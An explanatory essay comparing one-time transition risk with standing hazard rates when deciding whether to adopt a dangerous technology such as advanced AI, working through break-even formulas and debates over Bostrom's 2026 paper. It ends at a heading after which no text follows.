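# One-time transition risk and standing hazard rates in deciding whether to forgo a dangerous technology

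## What are the two kinds of risk, and what is a break-even probability?

Some technologies that could end human civilization could also make its future longer or better. Advanced artificial intelligence is a common example in the literature, and research on dangerous viruses is another. Philosophers and economists have asked whether humanity should adopt such a technology or forgo it for good. The answer depends largely on whether the danger arises only once, when people first build and use the technology, or recurs every year for as long as the technology exists.

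A civilization that forgoes the technology still faces other dangers, such as asteroids and nuclear weapons. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that a growing economic literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe, although risky technologies may already exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, likens developing AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The choice is therefore between two risky futures, and the task is to work out how much extra risk the better one is worth.

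An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice* (2020), described two cases other than extinction: a ruined world whose survivors live as foragers and can never rebuild, and a world that a totalitarian regime has permanently enslaved. A disaster that kills billions but leaves the survivors able to recover does not count.

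Relinquishment means deciding never to build or use the technology. Much recent work on AI is instead about postponement. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), for instance, models a regulator that can delay for about a year before a rival catches up. The regulator has to decide when and how fast to proceed, not whether to proceed at all.

### State risks and transition risks

Bostrom distinguished the two kinds of risk in chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, says he appears to have originated the distinction, but also notes that Nick Beckstead mentioned it in 2013.

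A state risk comes from being in a particular condition, and it grows with the time spent in that condition. The standard example is an asteroid strike. If nobody can deflect asteroids, a large one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it can arrive.

A step risk comes from the passage into a new condition, and its size does not in general depend on how long the passage takes. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. Ord's more descriptive term, in chapter 7 of *The Precipice*, is "transition risk". *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) presents the creation of the first superintelligent AI as a risk of this kind. In its account, total risk jumps when the system starts and then probably stops rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the AI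 can prevent all later ones. That the AI can prevent all later catastrophes is a strong additional assumption. A transition risk is over once civilization has survived it, but the definition does not imply that civilization is then safer from asteroids or war than it was before.

State risks tend to come from nature and transition risks from human invention, but the correlation is loose. The EA Forum entry notes the correlation and infers from it that most existential risk comes from moving into new conditions, since people now create far more of the risk than nature does. But Bostrom counted nuclear war, a human-made risk, among the state risks, because the longer rival powers live side by side without a common authority, the greater the chance that one of their conflicts becomes a catastrophe. People have remained exposed to this risk ever since the bomb was invented in 1945.

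One technology can also carry both kinds of risk. In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave work in a frontier virology laboratory as an example of transition risk. If that work makes the ability to engineer pathogens widespread, that ability is a state risk that lasts long after the experiment ends. Gan makes the same distinction in a model of an AI company. Training a stronger AI model with unknown properties creates a "step hazard", and having an AI model in the world creates a "state hazard" each month it is there.

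A standing hazard is the danger that a technology adds for as long as it exists. It is a state risk, where the state is a world that contains the technology.

### Hazard rates and the length of the future

The hazard rate helps compare the two forms of risk. It is the chance of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The unit is a century unless stated otherwise.

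Adding up a hazard rate over time overstates the probability of catastrophe, because later months endanger only a civilization that has survived the earlier ones. In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month lasts for a year. The twelve months add up to 0.12, but the chance of catastrophe within the year is about 11 percent. In general, a hazard that adds up to H over some period gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. For a constant hazard h per century, the chance of catastrophe within one century is therefore 1 − e^(−h).

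| Hazard rate h, per century | Chance of catastrophe within a century | Expected lifetime, in centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09995% | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.995% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 2 |
| 1 | 63% | 1 |

When the hazard is small, the rate and the probability are almost the same number, so confusing them does little harm. They differ more at high hazards, where the rate can exceed 1, the maximum for a probability.

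The expected lifetimes follow from the chance of survival. With a constant hazard h, the probability that civilization is still there after t centuries is e^(−ht). Each moment of the future adds to the expected lifetime in proportion to the chance of reaching it, so the expected lifetime is the area under this curve:

∫ e^(−ht) dt, from t = 0 to infinity, = 1/h.

The same reasoning holds for a die. The chance of a six is one in six on each throw, so it takes six throws on average to get the first six.

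Suppose each century of civilization has value v, whether that consists of lives, well-being, knowledge or anything else. The expected value of the future is then v times the expected number of centuries, or v/h. Halving the hazard rate h doubles this expected value, and so does doubling v. Most comparisons between adopting a technology and forgoing it rest on this tradeoff between the value of each century and the hazard rate.

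If h = 0.001 per century, civilization lasts 1,000 centuries (100,000 years) on average, and its future is worth 1,000v. There is an even chance that civilization ends within about 693 centuries, a 37 percent chance that it outlives 1,000, and a 5 percent chance that it outlives 3,000. After 500 safe centuries, the expected remaining lifetime is still 1,000 centuries because the hazard is constant.

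Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in an earlier version of their paper, cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the existential hazard from natural events is below one in 870,000 per year. That is about 0.0001 per century, so a civilization that faced only natural dangers could expect to last at least 8,700 centuries. The hazard in the worked case is roughly nine times that upper bound. Most people who worry about existential risk think the present hazard is far higher. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If every century were that dangerous, civilization could expect to last only about five and a half more centuries.

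David Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) uses a version of this model that moves in whole centuries. If the probability of catastrophe in each century is r, the future is worth v(1 − r)/r. At r = 0.1 percent that is 999v, almost the same as before. At r = 20 percent it is 4v, while the continuous formula gives about 4.5v. The results differ because Thorstad counts a century only if civilization survives to the end of it, while the continuous formula also counts the part of a century that civilization lives through before a catastrophe. The difference doesn't affect any important conclusion, but it explains why published figures can differ slightly for what looks like the same case.

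### The time of perils

Trammell and Aschenbrenner define cumulative risk as the hazard rate added up over all future time, and civilization has some chance of lasting forever only if that sum is finite. Under any constant hazard, however small, the sum is infinite and civilization is certain to end eventually. The sum is also infinite if the hazard falls toward zero too slowly, for example as 1/(1 + t). If the hazard falls as 1/(1 + t)², the sum is 1, and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−1), or about 37 percent.

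Many writers on existential risk expect the hazard to fall. They call the present the "time of perils", a limited period of high existential risk, followed by a lasting fall to a low level if civilization survives it. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). Sagan imagined a progression that many planets might share, in which a species discovers the laws of nature, learns that this knowledge can both save and take lives on an enormous scale, and soon builds devices that can alter its world. Some civilizations limit what they may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. In Sagan's account, the technology that for the first time lets a species on Earth wipe itself out also provides a way out of the danger, because it lets that species travel to the planets and the stars. He noted that both abilities arrive within a few centuries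 in a history of 4.5 billion years.

The moral philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar claim in *On What Matters* (2011). He wrote that people now live at the "hinge of history" and that humanity will have survived its most dangerous period if it acts wisely over the next few centuries. Ord's "precipice" is the same idea. He told Fitch that the period began with the atomic bomb, when the risks humanity posed to itself first rose above the natural background. He pictured it as a narrow ledge that humanity has to walk along because it cannot step back.

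Thorstad, who thinks the hypothesis is probably false, gives it a usable form in which risk stays high for several centuries and then drops to a low level. Because that level is above zero, civilization still ends at some point, but its expected lifetime after the drop can be very long. If the hazard falls from 0.2 to 0.001 per century, a civilization that survives until the drop can expect to last another 1,000 centuries, compared with five if the hazard had stayed at 0.2.

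Adopting a dangerous technology could end a civilization's time of perils if the technology carries only a transition risk and otherwise makes the world much safer. A technology with a large standing hazard cannot do this, whatever else it improves, because the world stays dangerous for as long as the technology exists.

### Break-even risk

A break-even probability is the level of risk at which taking a gamble and declining it are equally good on average. For example, a patient may face an operation that could kill them but would, if it succeeded, extend their remaining life from ten years to twenty. If the risk of death is 50 percent, the operation offers ten years on average, the same as going without it, so 50 percent is the break-even probability. At a risk of 30 percent, the operation offers fourteen years on average and is the better choice, while at 60 percent it offers eight and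 is the worse one. A drug that the patient had to take for life, with a small added risk of death every year, would need a different calculation, because the risk would continue through the years the drug was supposed to add.

The break-even probability is the one-time risk at which adopting a technology and forgoing it have equal expected value. The break-even hazard is the corresponding threshold for a permanent danger. Both thresholds depend on what the technology offers, and how dangerous it actually is has to be estimated separately.

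| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v0, h0 | Value per century and hazard rate on the restrained path, the future without the technology |
| v1, h1 | Value per century and hazard rate on the technology path, leaving out the danger that the technology itself adds |
| p | One-time transition risk: the probability that adopting the technology causes a catastrophe, once |
| d | Standing hazard: the extra hazard rate that the technology adds for as long as it exists |
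| p*, d* | The break-even values of p and d |

The restrained path is worth v0/h0. The technology path would be worth v1/h1 if the technology were harmless. A one-time risk p multiplies that value by 1 − p, while a standing hazard d replaces h1 with h1 + d. Some risk can be worth taking if the technology makes each century better, so that v1 is larger than v0, or if it protects against other threats, as vaccines and asteroid defenses do, so that h1 is smaller than h0. If it does neither, both break-even values are zero and no risk is worth taking.

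The comparison rests on several assumptions, most of which philosophers dispute. One is that the decision-maker maximizes expected value. Such a decision-maker would choose an even chance of 2,100 centuries or nothing over a certain 1,000 centuries, because the gamble is worth 1,050 centuries on average. Many thoughtful people would refuse it. Thorstad mentions several recent challenges to the decision theory, consequentialism and population ethics behind such arguments, but grants all three so that he can argue from his opponents' premises.

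Another assumption is that the 900th century from now counts as much as the next one, and that people who do not yet exist count as much as people who do. Bostrom drops this assumption in his 2026 paper and asks only what would be good for people already alive, who have little to gain from the part of a 1,000-century future that comes after their own lifetimes.

Within each path, v and h stay constant. This is a simplification, since populations and living standards may grow, and the time of perils by definition involves a changing h.

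Finally, the formulas assume that the time after an existential catastrophe has zero value. This is a natural assumption for extinction but a rough one for Ord's other cases, because a planet of foragers would presumably have some value, and a permanent tyranny might be worse than an empty world. The break-even risk would be lower than the formulas give if the time after the catastrophe had negative value, and higher if it had positive value.

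## How large a one-time risk would be worth taking?

If a technology is dangerous only once, the break-even probability takes a few lines to derive. Forgoing the technology is worth v0/h0 and adopting it is worth (1 − p) × v1/h1, so adopting is the better choice when

(1 − p) × v1/h1 > v0/h0.

Dividing both sides by v1/h1 gives 1 − p > (v0 h1)/(v1 h0). The left side is the chance of surviving the transition, so the right side is the lowest chance of survival at which the gamble pays. The break-even probability is the remainder:

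p* = 1 − (v0 h1)/(v1 h0).

Let R be the value of the technology path if the transition succeeds, divided by the value of the restrained path. The formula then becomes p* = 1 − 1/R. If success would double the value of the future, R is 2 and the break-even probability is 50 percent, as it was for the patient whose operation could turn ten years into twenty.

The table works through three cases. In all of them h0 is 0.001 per century.

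| What the technology does if it succeeds | Value of forgoing | Value of success | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes each century ten times better (v1 = 10v0, h1 = 0.001) | 1,000v0 | 10,000v0 | 90% |
| Does the same and removes nearly all other danger (v1 = 10v0, h1 = 0.000001) | 1,000v0 | 10,000,000v0 | 99.99% |
| Changes nothing (v1 = v0, h1 = 0.001) | 1,000v0 | 1,000v0 | 0 |

The break-even risk p* depends only on the ratio of the two hazard rates, not on their absolute level. If the rates in the top row were 0.2 without the technology and 0.02 after success, forgoing would be worth 5v0 and success 50v0, and p* would still be 90 percent. A civilization that is already safe has more to lose from the gamble, but proportionally more to gain. High background danger still matters because it leaves the technology more danger to remove.

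### Why the threshold approaches 100 percent, and when it is negative

Each tenfold increase in R divides the required chance of survival by ten. That chance is 10 percent when R is 10, 1 percent when R is 100 and 0.01 percent when R is 10,000. The break-even probability of catastrophe approaches 100 percent as R grows but never reaches it while R is finite, because a certain catastrophe is worth nothing however large the benefit of surviving would have been.

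The results at this end of the scale are hard to accept. Suppose the technology in the middle row carries a risk of 99.9 percent. Adopting it is then worth 10,000v0 on average, ten times as much as forgoing it, even though 999 out of every 1,000 civilizations that adopted it would perish at once and all the value would come from the one that survived. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, discusses a similar calculation that favors caution. A one-in-a-million chance that a new AI model kills all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. Häggström gives that number serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying a very small probability by a very large consequence. The same doubt applies to a one-in-a-thousand chance of an enormous future.

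A small gain justifies only a small risk. If the technology would make the future 10 percent more valuable, the break-even risk is about 9 percent, and if it would make the future 2 percent more valuable, the break-even risk is about 2 percent. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives 2 percent as a possible value for his "Faust parameter", the chance of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. If that were his break-even risk, those answers would make the future only about 2 percent more valuable. I doubt many people with thresholds this low think the gain is so small. More likely they are unwilling to risk everything even when the expected value is favorable, which the formula doesn't account for.

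When R is below 1, the break-even probability p* is negative, which means that adopting the technology would be a mistake even if the transition were perfectly safe. Suppose the technology makes each century ten times better, but people come to depend on it so heavily that an asteroid or a supervolcano is twenty times more likely to wipe them out. Then R is one half and p* is −100 percent.

If the time after a catastrophe is worth C instead of zero, and the two futures are worth V0 and V1, the break-even probability becomes

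p* = (V1 − V0)/(V1 − C).

If the catastrophe in the top row were a permanent tyranny as bad as the successful future is good, C would be −10,000v0 and the threshold would fall from 90 percent to 45 percent.

### Bostrom's version for people now alive

Bostrom's 2026 working paper applies the same algebra to individual lives. Its simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it, where a launch kills everyone with probability x. In place of the hazard to civilization, Bostrom uses the yearly death rate of individuals, m0 before the launch and m1 after a successful one. In place of the value of a century he uses the quality of a year of life, q0 before and q1 after. A launch raises the quality-adjusted life expectancy of people now alive if

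x < 1 − (q0 m1)/(q1 m0).

Bostrom takes the average person to have about 40 years left, because global life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He then supposes that superintelligence would make rejuvenation possible and hold everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07 percent, the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that constant risk, a person would live about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the chance that launching kills everyone, and a year of life is equally good in both cases, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below about 97 percent.

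Bostrom also gives thresholds for better lives and for a much smaller gain in length:

| Remaining years after success | Life equally good | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he had picked the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily. He wanted to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of AI risk, because he had seen opponents of AI claim or imply the opposite. The exact number makes little difference to the threshold, which would still be 94 percent at 700 years. The threshold depends much more on whether superintelligence would defeat aging at all, and whether anything else would. If ordinary medicine could bring people to 1,400 years without superintelligence, the threshold at equal quality would be zero.

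The threshold also depends on who gets the extra years. Another participant in the discussion asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got them. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and the threshold would fall to about 0.001 percent.

Counting only people now alive has an even larger effect. Suppose that superintelligence lengthens lives to 1,400 years and changes nothing else, and that the population stays at eight billion. Eight billion people then live through every century on either path, although generations replace each other faster on the restrained path. If a year of life is worth the same whoever lives it, then v1 equals v0, h1 equals h0, and p* is zero for civilization, compared with 97 percent for the people alive today.

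Counting future generations doesn't always give a low threshold. If superintelligence also made each century ten times better, p* for civilization would be 90 percent, as in the top row of the earlier table. Bostrom left the analysis that includes future generations to later work. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few percent, and noted that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Binder's figure is not directly comparable with 97 percent, because people in that model can also wait for a safer system.

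### Objections to the 97 percent figure

In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Häggström criticizes Bostrom's paper for leaving out most of what people care about. It ignores future generations, which Häggström finds striking because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to make them central. It also measures people's well-being rather than what they want. Häggström guesses that ordinary people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would find the question absurd. He offers no survey, but most people would probably refuse a risk anywhere near 97 percent.

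That refusal conflicts with the model partly because the model assumes that 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom concedes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, which is the break-even gamble when R is 2. His later models give each additional year less value than the one before. At the rate he takes from health economics, the value of a life grows with its length to the power 0.74. In the simple choice between launching and never launching, this lowers the threshold only modestly, from 97 percent to about 93. For somebody who thinks 1,400 years would be only twice as good as 40, the threshold is 50 percent.

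Häggström also objects that nobody should take a step this momentous without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, and that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. In his 2025 paper, Häggström had conceded that the medical rule does not carry over directly, since a veto for every person on Earth would amount to a ban. He asked instead for democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. When a commenter raised a related point, Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision about an operation, but that someone can still analyze the tradeoffs to inform it, whoever ought to decide. That answer seems right but incomplete. Voters can use a break-even probability to judge what a gamble is worth under certain assumptions, but it gives no one the authority to take the gamble on their behalf.

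Another commenter on Bostrom's paper objects to a footnote that allows the reader to take the probability of doom as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The commenter considers a deal that is certain to kill 97 percent of people now and gives the remaining 3 percent lives of 1,400 years. The average is 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, which is more than the 40 years people could expect without the deal. Bostrom's simplest model treats this deal as exactly as good as a gamble with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone, and the commenter expects nearly everyone to find the deal abhorrent. Yet for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, the gamble is worse, because the deal's survivors could have descendants and rebuild. A person who rejects the deal should therefore reject the gamble as well.

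The formula for civilization distinguishes between the two cases. If the survivors recover, the deaths of 97 percent of humanity are not an existential catastrophe, and most of the 1,000-century future remains. The two cases are equal only if the interests of people now alive are all that counts.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97 percent. It was not meant to show that a risk that high is acceptable. The model leaves out, among other things, how the gains and losses fall on different people, so the paper goes on to more elaborate models. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the two had the same consequences by some measure. The commenter accepted the correction about the simple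 model but held that the objection also applies to the elaborate ones, where launching can still be optimal at a substantial risk.

I think Bostrom is right about what the calculation proves, and his paper states that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. But some of the paper's wording supports the stronger reading. Its threshold tables are headed "Acceptable AI-risk", and the abstract says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which a writer benefits from a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom told commenters that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. He thinks it is worth working out because it could be one component of a more plausible view.

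### Surgery and Russian roulette

Bostrom makes a claim about which model of risk applies when he compares superintelligence to surgery. His patient has advanced heart disease and, without an operation, can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that accumulates. The operation carries a much higher risk of dying during it, but if it succeeds, the patient can expect many years of better health. In the notation used here, the patient has a high h0, the operation adds a one-time risk p, and success brings a lower h1 and a higher v1.

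In Russian roulette, by contrast, a player who pulls the trigger and survives is no better off than one who puts the gun down. R is therefore 1 and the break-even probability is zero, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of death would be too high.

Anyone who prefers the surgery comparison has to believe that going without superintelligence is dangerous and that superintelligence would make things much better. Bostrom argues for both. He points out that 170,000 people die every day, and that technologies other than AI look set to raise the background level of existential risk. The deaths establish the danger for individuals, who are all going to die, but not for civilization, which can outlast its members. In the worked cases above, an individual's death rate before the launch is 2,500 times civilization's hazard rate.

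The comparison with surgery also holds only if the danger ends when the operation does. Bostrom assumes this in his model, where the death rate drops to its new level after a successful launch and stays there, with no further risk from the AI. He acknowledges that the real launch may be a long series of advances and deployments, but expects the main considerations to still apply.

Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) believe there is no way to control an AI that can improve itself. Bostrom was answering their article, *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, among others. Yampolskiy told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that safety would require a "perpetual safety machine" that never fails, however advanced AI becomes, and called for a permanent ban. If he is right, the danger continues even if we survive the launch, so p is the wrong quantity to estimate.

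Repeated releases can also turn a one-time risk into a nearly permanent one. Häggström warns that a company willing to accept a 2 percent risk for one AI model would presumably accept it again for the next, and so would its competitors. After 35 such releases, the chance that civilization had survived would be just under 50 percent. A break-even probability therefore has to apply to the total risk of the transition. To keep that total at 2 percent over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06 percent.

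## How large a permanent risk would be worth accepting?

A technology that stays dangerous for as long as it exists raises the hazard rate in every century, so the technology path is worth v1/(h1 + d). Adopting the technology is the better choice when

v1/(h1 + d) > v0/h0.

The condition holds when h1 + d, the total hazard on the technology path, is below h0 v1/v0. Subtracting the other dangers from that limit gives the break-even hazard:

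d* = h0 v1/v0 − h1.

Suppose again that the technology makes each century ten times better and leaves the other dangers as they are, so that v1 = 10v0 and both h0 and h1 are 0.001 per century. The technology is then worth accepting if the total hazard is at most 0.01 per century. This makes d* 0.009, or a chance of about 0.9 percent per century that the technology ends civilization. If the danger came only once, the same benefits would justify a risk of up to 90 percent.

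At both break-even points, civilization can expect 100 centuries with the technology. A one-time risk of 90 percent leaves a one-in-ten chance of a future that lasts 1,000 centuries on average. A total hazard of 0.01 per century involves no initial risk but cuts the expected length of the future from 1,000 centuries to 100. Each century with the technology is worth ten without it, so these 100 centuries are worth as much as the 1,000 expected without it. A tenfold better future therefore justifies at most a tenfold higher total hazard, because ten times the hazard cuts the expected lifetime to a tenth.

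The table compares the two kinds of threshold, with h0 at 0.001 per century throughout.

| What the technology does, apart from its own danger | Highest total hazard | d* | p* for a one-time danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes each century ten times better (h1 = 0.001) | 0.01 | 0.009 | 90% |
| Does the same and removes nearly all other danger (h1 = 0.000001) | 0.01 | 0.009999 | 99.99% |
| Only removes nearly all other danger (v1 = v0, h1 = 0.000001) | 0.001 | 0.000999 | 99.9% |
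| Changes nothing | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

Protection against other threats is worth much less when the technology remains dangerous. In the second row, protection makes a successful one-time gamble a thousand times more valuable but raises d* only from 0.009 to 0.009999. This is because protection justifies only as much additional standing hazard from the technology as it removes from other sources. A technology that offers only protection, as in the third row, must therefore be less dangerous than the threats it removes.

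The break-even hazard, d*, also depends on how dangerous the world already is, whereas p* depends only on the ratio of the two hazard rates. It is higher in a more dangerous world, because a civilization that expects to end soon has little to lose by shortening its future further. At an existing hazard of 0.1 percent a year, or 0.1 per century, a technology that makes life ten times better would break even if it added a hazard of 0.9 per century, which is a 59 percent chance of catastrophe each century. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the EA Forum, notes that even a constant hazard might be far below 0.1 percent a year, because the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks his colleague Nicholas Stern overestimated it by a factor of at least ten. If the existing hazard is a tenth of Stern's figure, d* is also a tenth as large.

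### The Simple Model

Much of the literature on this tradeoff starts from Thorstad's whole-century model, which he calls the Simple Model. It goes back to Ord's *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014) and Sittler's *The expected value of the long-term future* (2018), a manuscript that Thorstad cites under the name Thomas Adamczewski. Its formula for the value of the future, v(1 − r)/r, is v times the sum of the chances of surviving one century, two centuries and so on. The future is therefore worth four centuries at a risk of 20 percent per century and nearly 1,000 at 0.1 percent.

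Thorstad calculates from the model that cutting the present century's risk by a fraction f, while leaving later risks alone, gains fv, whatever r is. Halving a risk of 20 percent, for example, adds 10 percentage points to the chance of surviving the century. Survival is worth 5v, for the present century plus the four that civilization can expect afterward, so the gain is 0.5v. Halving a risk of 2 percent adds only one percentage point, but survival is then worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.5v. Sittler quotes Ord's comment that "there is no sweet spot between these extremes".

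A permanent reduction is worth much more. If people cut the risk by a fraction f in every century, Thorstad's formula for the gain is

f/(1 − f) × v/r.

Cutting a 1 percent risk per century by nine tenths is worth 0.9v if the cut lasts for one century and 900v if it lasts forever. A civilization gives up about the same 900v when it accepts a standing hazard of 0.9 percent per century on top of a background risk of 0.1 percent. At a risk of 20 percent, however, even a permanent cut of nine tenths is worth only 45v, because the remaining 2 percent per century still ends civilization fairly soon.

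### Why a permanent hazard limits the value of the future

However safe a technology makes the world in other ways, its own standing hazard, d, caps the value of the technology path at v1/d. If d is 0.009 per century, the cap is about 111 centuries' worth of value. Writers who call the future astronomically valuable are usually thinking of millions or billions of years, and even a very small permanent hazard can make a future that long very unlikely. Sittler gives the example of a one-in-a-million risk per century, which makes it virtually impossible to survive for a billion years. The chance of surviving all ten million of those centuries is about one in 22,000.

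Nick Beckstead has argued that it would be overconfident to put humanity's chance of lasting a billion years below 1 percent. If the hazard is constant, a 1 percent chance requires a total hazard of no more than about 0.0000005 per century, nearly 20,000 times lower than the break-even hazard in the worked case. Sittler doubts that Beckstead's figure is as cautious as it sounds, because surviving a billion years means surviving each of ten million centuries. Anyone who accepts the figure must expect either an extremely low hazard or one that falls over time, as in the time of perils hypothesis.

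The cap limits how long the future can be, but not how good each century can be. If the technology made every century a million times better, a total hazard of 1,000 per century would be acceptable under the formula, even though civilization would then last only about five weeks on average. The arithmetic is correct, since five weeks at a million times the value equals 1,000 ordinary centuries. But this result depends on the whole improvement arriving on the first day, whereas real improvements take time and a civilization has to survive long enough to enjoy them.

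### What changes when value grows

Thorstad considers two ways later centuries might be better than the present one. With linear growth, the tenth century from now is worth ten times v, and the whole future is worth v(1 − r)/r². With quadratic growth, the tenth century is worth a hundred times v, and the whole future is worth v(1 − r)(2 − r)/r³. The figures below show the value he calculates for cutting the present century's risk by a tenth. Each would be 0.1v if value did not grow.

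| Risk in each century | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5v | 4.5v |
| 2% | 5v | 495v |
| 0.2% | 50v | 49,950v |
| 0.02% | 500v | about 5,000,000v |

Growth therefore adds a great deal of value, but mainly for civilizations that are already fairly safe. At a risk of 20 percent per century, few last long enough to reach the best centuries. Raising the risk from 0.2 percent to 20 percent per century makes the same effort a hundred times less valuable under linear growth and about ten thousand times less valuable under quadratic growth.

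In *High risk, low reward* (2023), a later version of the paper, Thorstad adds cubic growth, which might describe a civilization that settles space in all directions at a steady speed. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 60.5v if the risk is 20 percent and about 75 million v if it is 0.2 percent. Thorstad is wary of the assumption, since demographic models project a shrinking population and even a spacefaring civilization would have to keep expanding aggressively for many centuries.

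If the risk stays above some positive level, the expected value of the future is finite under linear, quadratic or cubic growth. Muñoz Morán proves this in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, by comparing what successive centuries contribute. The proportional gain from one century to the next shrinks toward zero, while the chance of survival keeps falling by at least a fixed percentage each century. Eventually the risk outweighs the growth, and from then on each century adds less expected value than the one before.

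Exponential growth is the exception, because it can offset a constant risk indefinitely. Sittler calculates that population growth of about 11 percent per century would cancel a risk of 10 percent per century. If that growth could continue forever, the future would have infinite expected value despite the risk. Sittler points out that physics rules this out, and that the best we can hope for in the long run is cubic growth, as civilization expands outward in a sphere. Economic growth cannot stay exponential either. *High risk, low reward* calculates that at 2.1 percent a year, average income would grow from $12,000 to more than 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries.

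### Which path can grow

The effect of growth on the break-even hazard depends on whether forgoing the technology also means forgoing the growth. Let a century that lies t centuries ahead be worth v0 × t on the restrained path and v1 × t on the technology path. A path with growth v and hazard h is then worth

∫ v t e^(−ht) dt, from t = 0 to infinity, = v/h².

Doubling the hazard now cuts the value of the future to a quarter instead of a half, because civilization loses its latest and best centuries. If both paths grow this way, adopting the technology is better when v1/(h1 + d)² > v0/h0², or

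h1 + d < h0 √(v1/v0).

If v1 = 10v0 and both background hazards are 0.001 per century, the highest tolerable total hazard is about 0.0032 per century, compared with 0.01 without growth. Subtracting the background hazard leaves about 0.0022 for the technology itself.

If only the technology path grows, and the restrained path stays at v0 per century, the condition is v1/(h1 + d)² > v0/h0, or

h1 + d < √(h0 v1/v0).

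The limit is now 0.1 per century, of which the technology can account for 0.099. Civilization would then last ten centuries on average, compared with 1,000 on the restrained path. About three quarters of the value of the technology path would come after the tenth century, and civilization would have a 37 percent chance of surviving that long.

Faster growth widens the gap:

| Growth in the value of a century | Highest total hazard if both paths grow | If only the technology path grows |
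|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Linear | 0.0032 | 0.1 |
| Quadratic | 0.0022 | 0.27 |
| Cubic | 0.0018 | 0.49 |

The tolerated hazard thus depends heavily on which path can grow. Under linear growth, it differs by a factor of about 32 between the case where both paths grow and the case where only the technology path does. This factor is 1/√h0, so it increases as civilization without the technology becomes safer, but it doesn't depend on how much better the technology makes life. The tolerated one-time risk, p*, is less sensitive to growth. It stays at 90 percent if both paths grow linearly and rises to 99.99 percent if only the technology path does.

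A technology could also bring a large immediate improvement but then cause civilization to stagnate, whereas value would have kept growing without it. In the linear case, the highest tolerable total hazard would be h0² v1/v0, or 0.00001 per century. The background hazard of 0.001 already exceeds that, so d* is negative and civilization should refuse the technology even if it carries no risk.

The low limit of 0.0032 holds only if growth continues for a very long time. If both paths grow linearly for 20 centuries and then stop, the highest tolerable total hazard is about 0.0092, nearly the same as without growth. If only the technology path grows, stopping growth after 20 centuries lowers the limit slightly, from 0.1 to about 0.092, because few civilizations with so high a hazard would last much longer than that. Someone who expects growth to end within a few thousand years can therefore largely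 ignore it if it would happen on both paths, but not if forgoing the technology would prevent it.

The higher limits hold only if growth begins immediately. At a total hazard of 0.49, a civilization that needed ten centuries to begin settling other stars would have a 0.7 percent chance of surviving long enough to start.

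## Why can the same risk this century lead to opposite verdicts?

Suppose two people agree that a technology has a 20 percent chance of ending civilization this century, but would make each century ten times better and leave the risk from other dangers at 0.001 per century. One thinks the technology's danger will be over in a hundred years, while the other thinks it will recur every century for as long as the technology exists. If both maximize expected value, they should disagree about whether to adopt it.

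If the danger comes only once, adopting the technology is worth 0.8 × 10,000v0, or 8,000v0, compared with 1,000v0 for forgoing it. If the danger recurs, a 20 percent risk per century corresponds to a standing hazard of 0.223, because 1 − e^(−0.223) is 0.2. The total hazard is then 0.224, and adopting the technology is worth 10v0/0.224, or about 45v0, which is less than a twentieth of the value of forgoing it.

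Living through the century would not settle the disagreement, since both people gave civilization the same 80 percent chance of getting that far.

### A danger that lasts for a limited time

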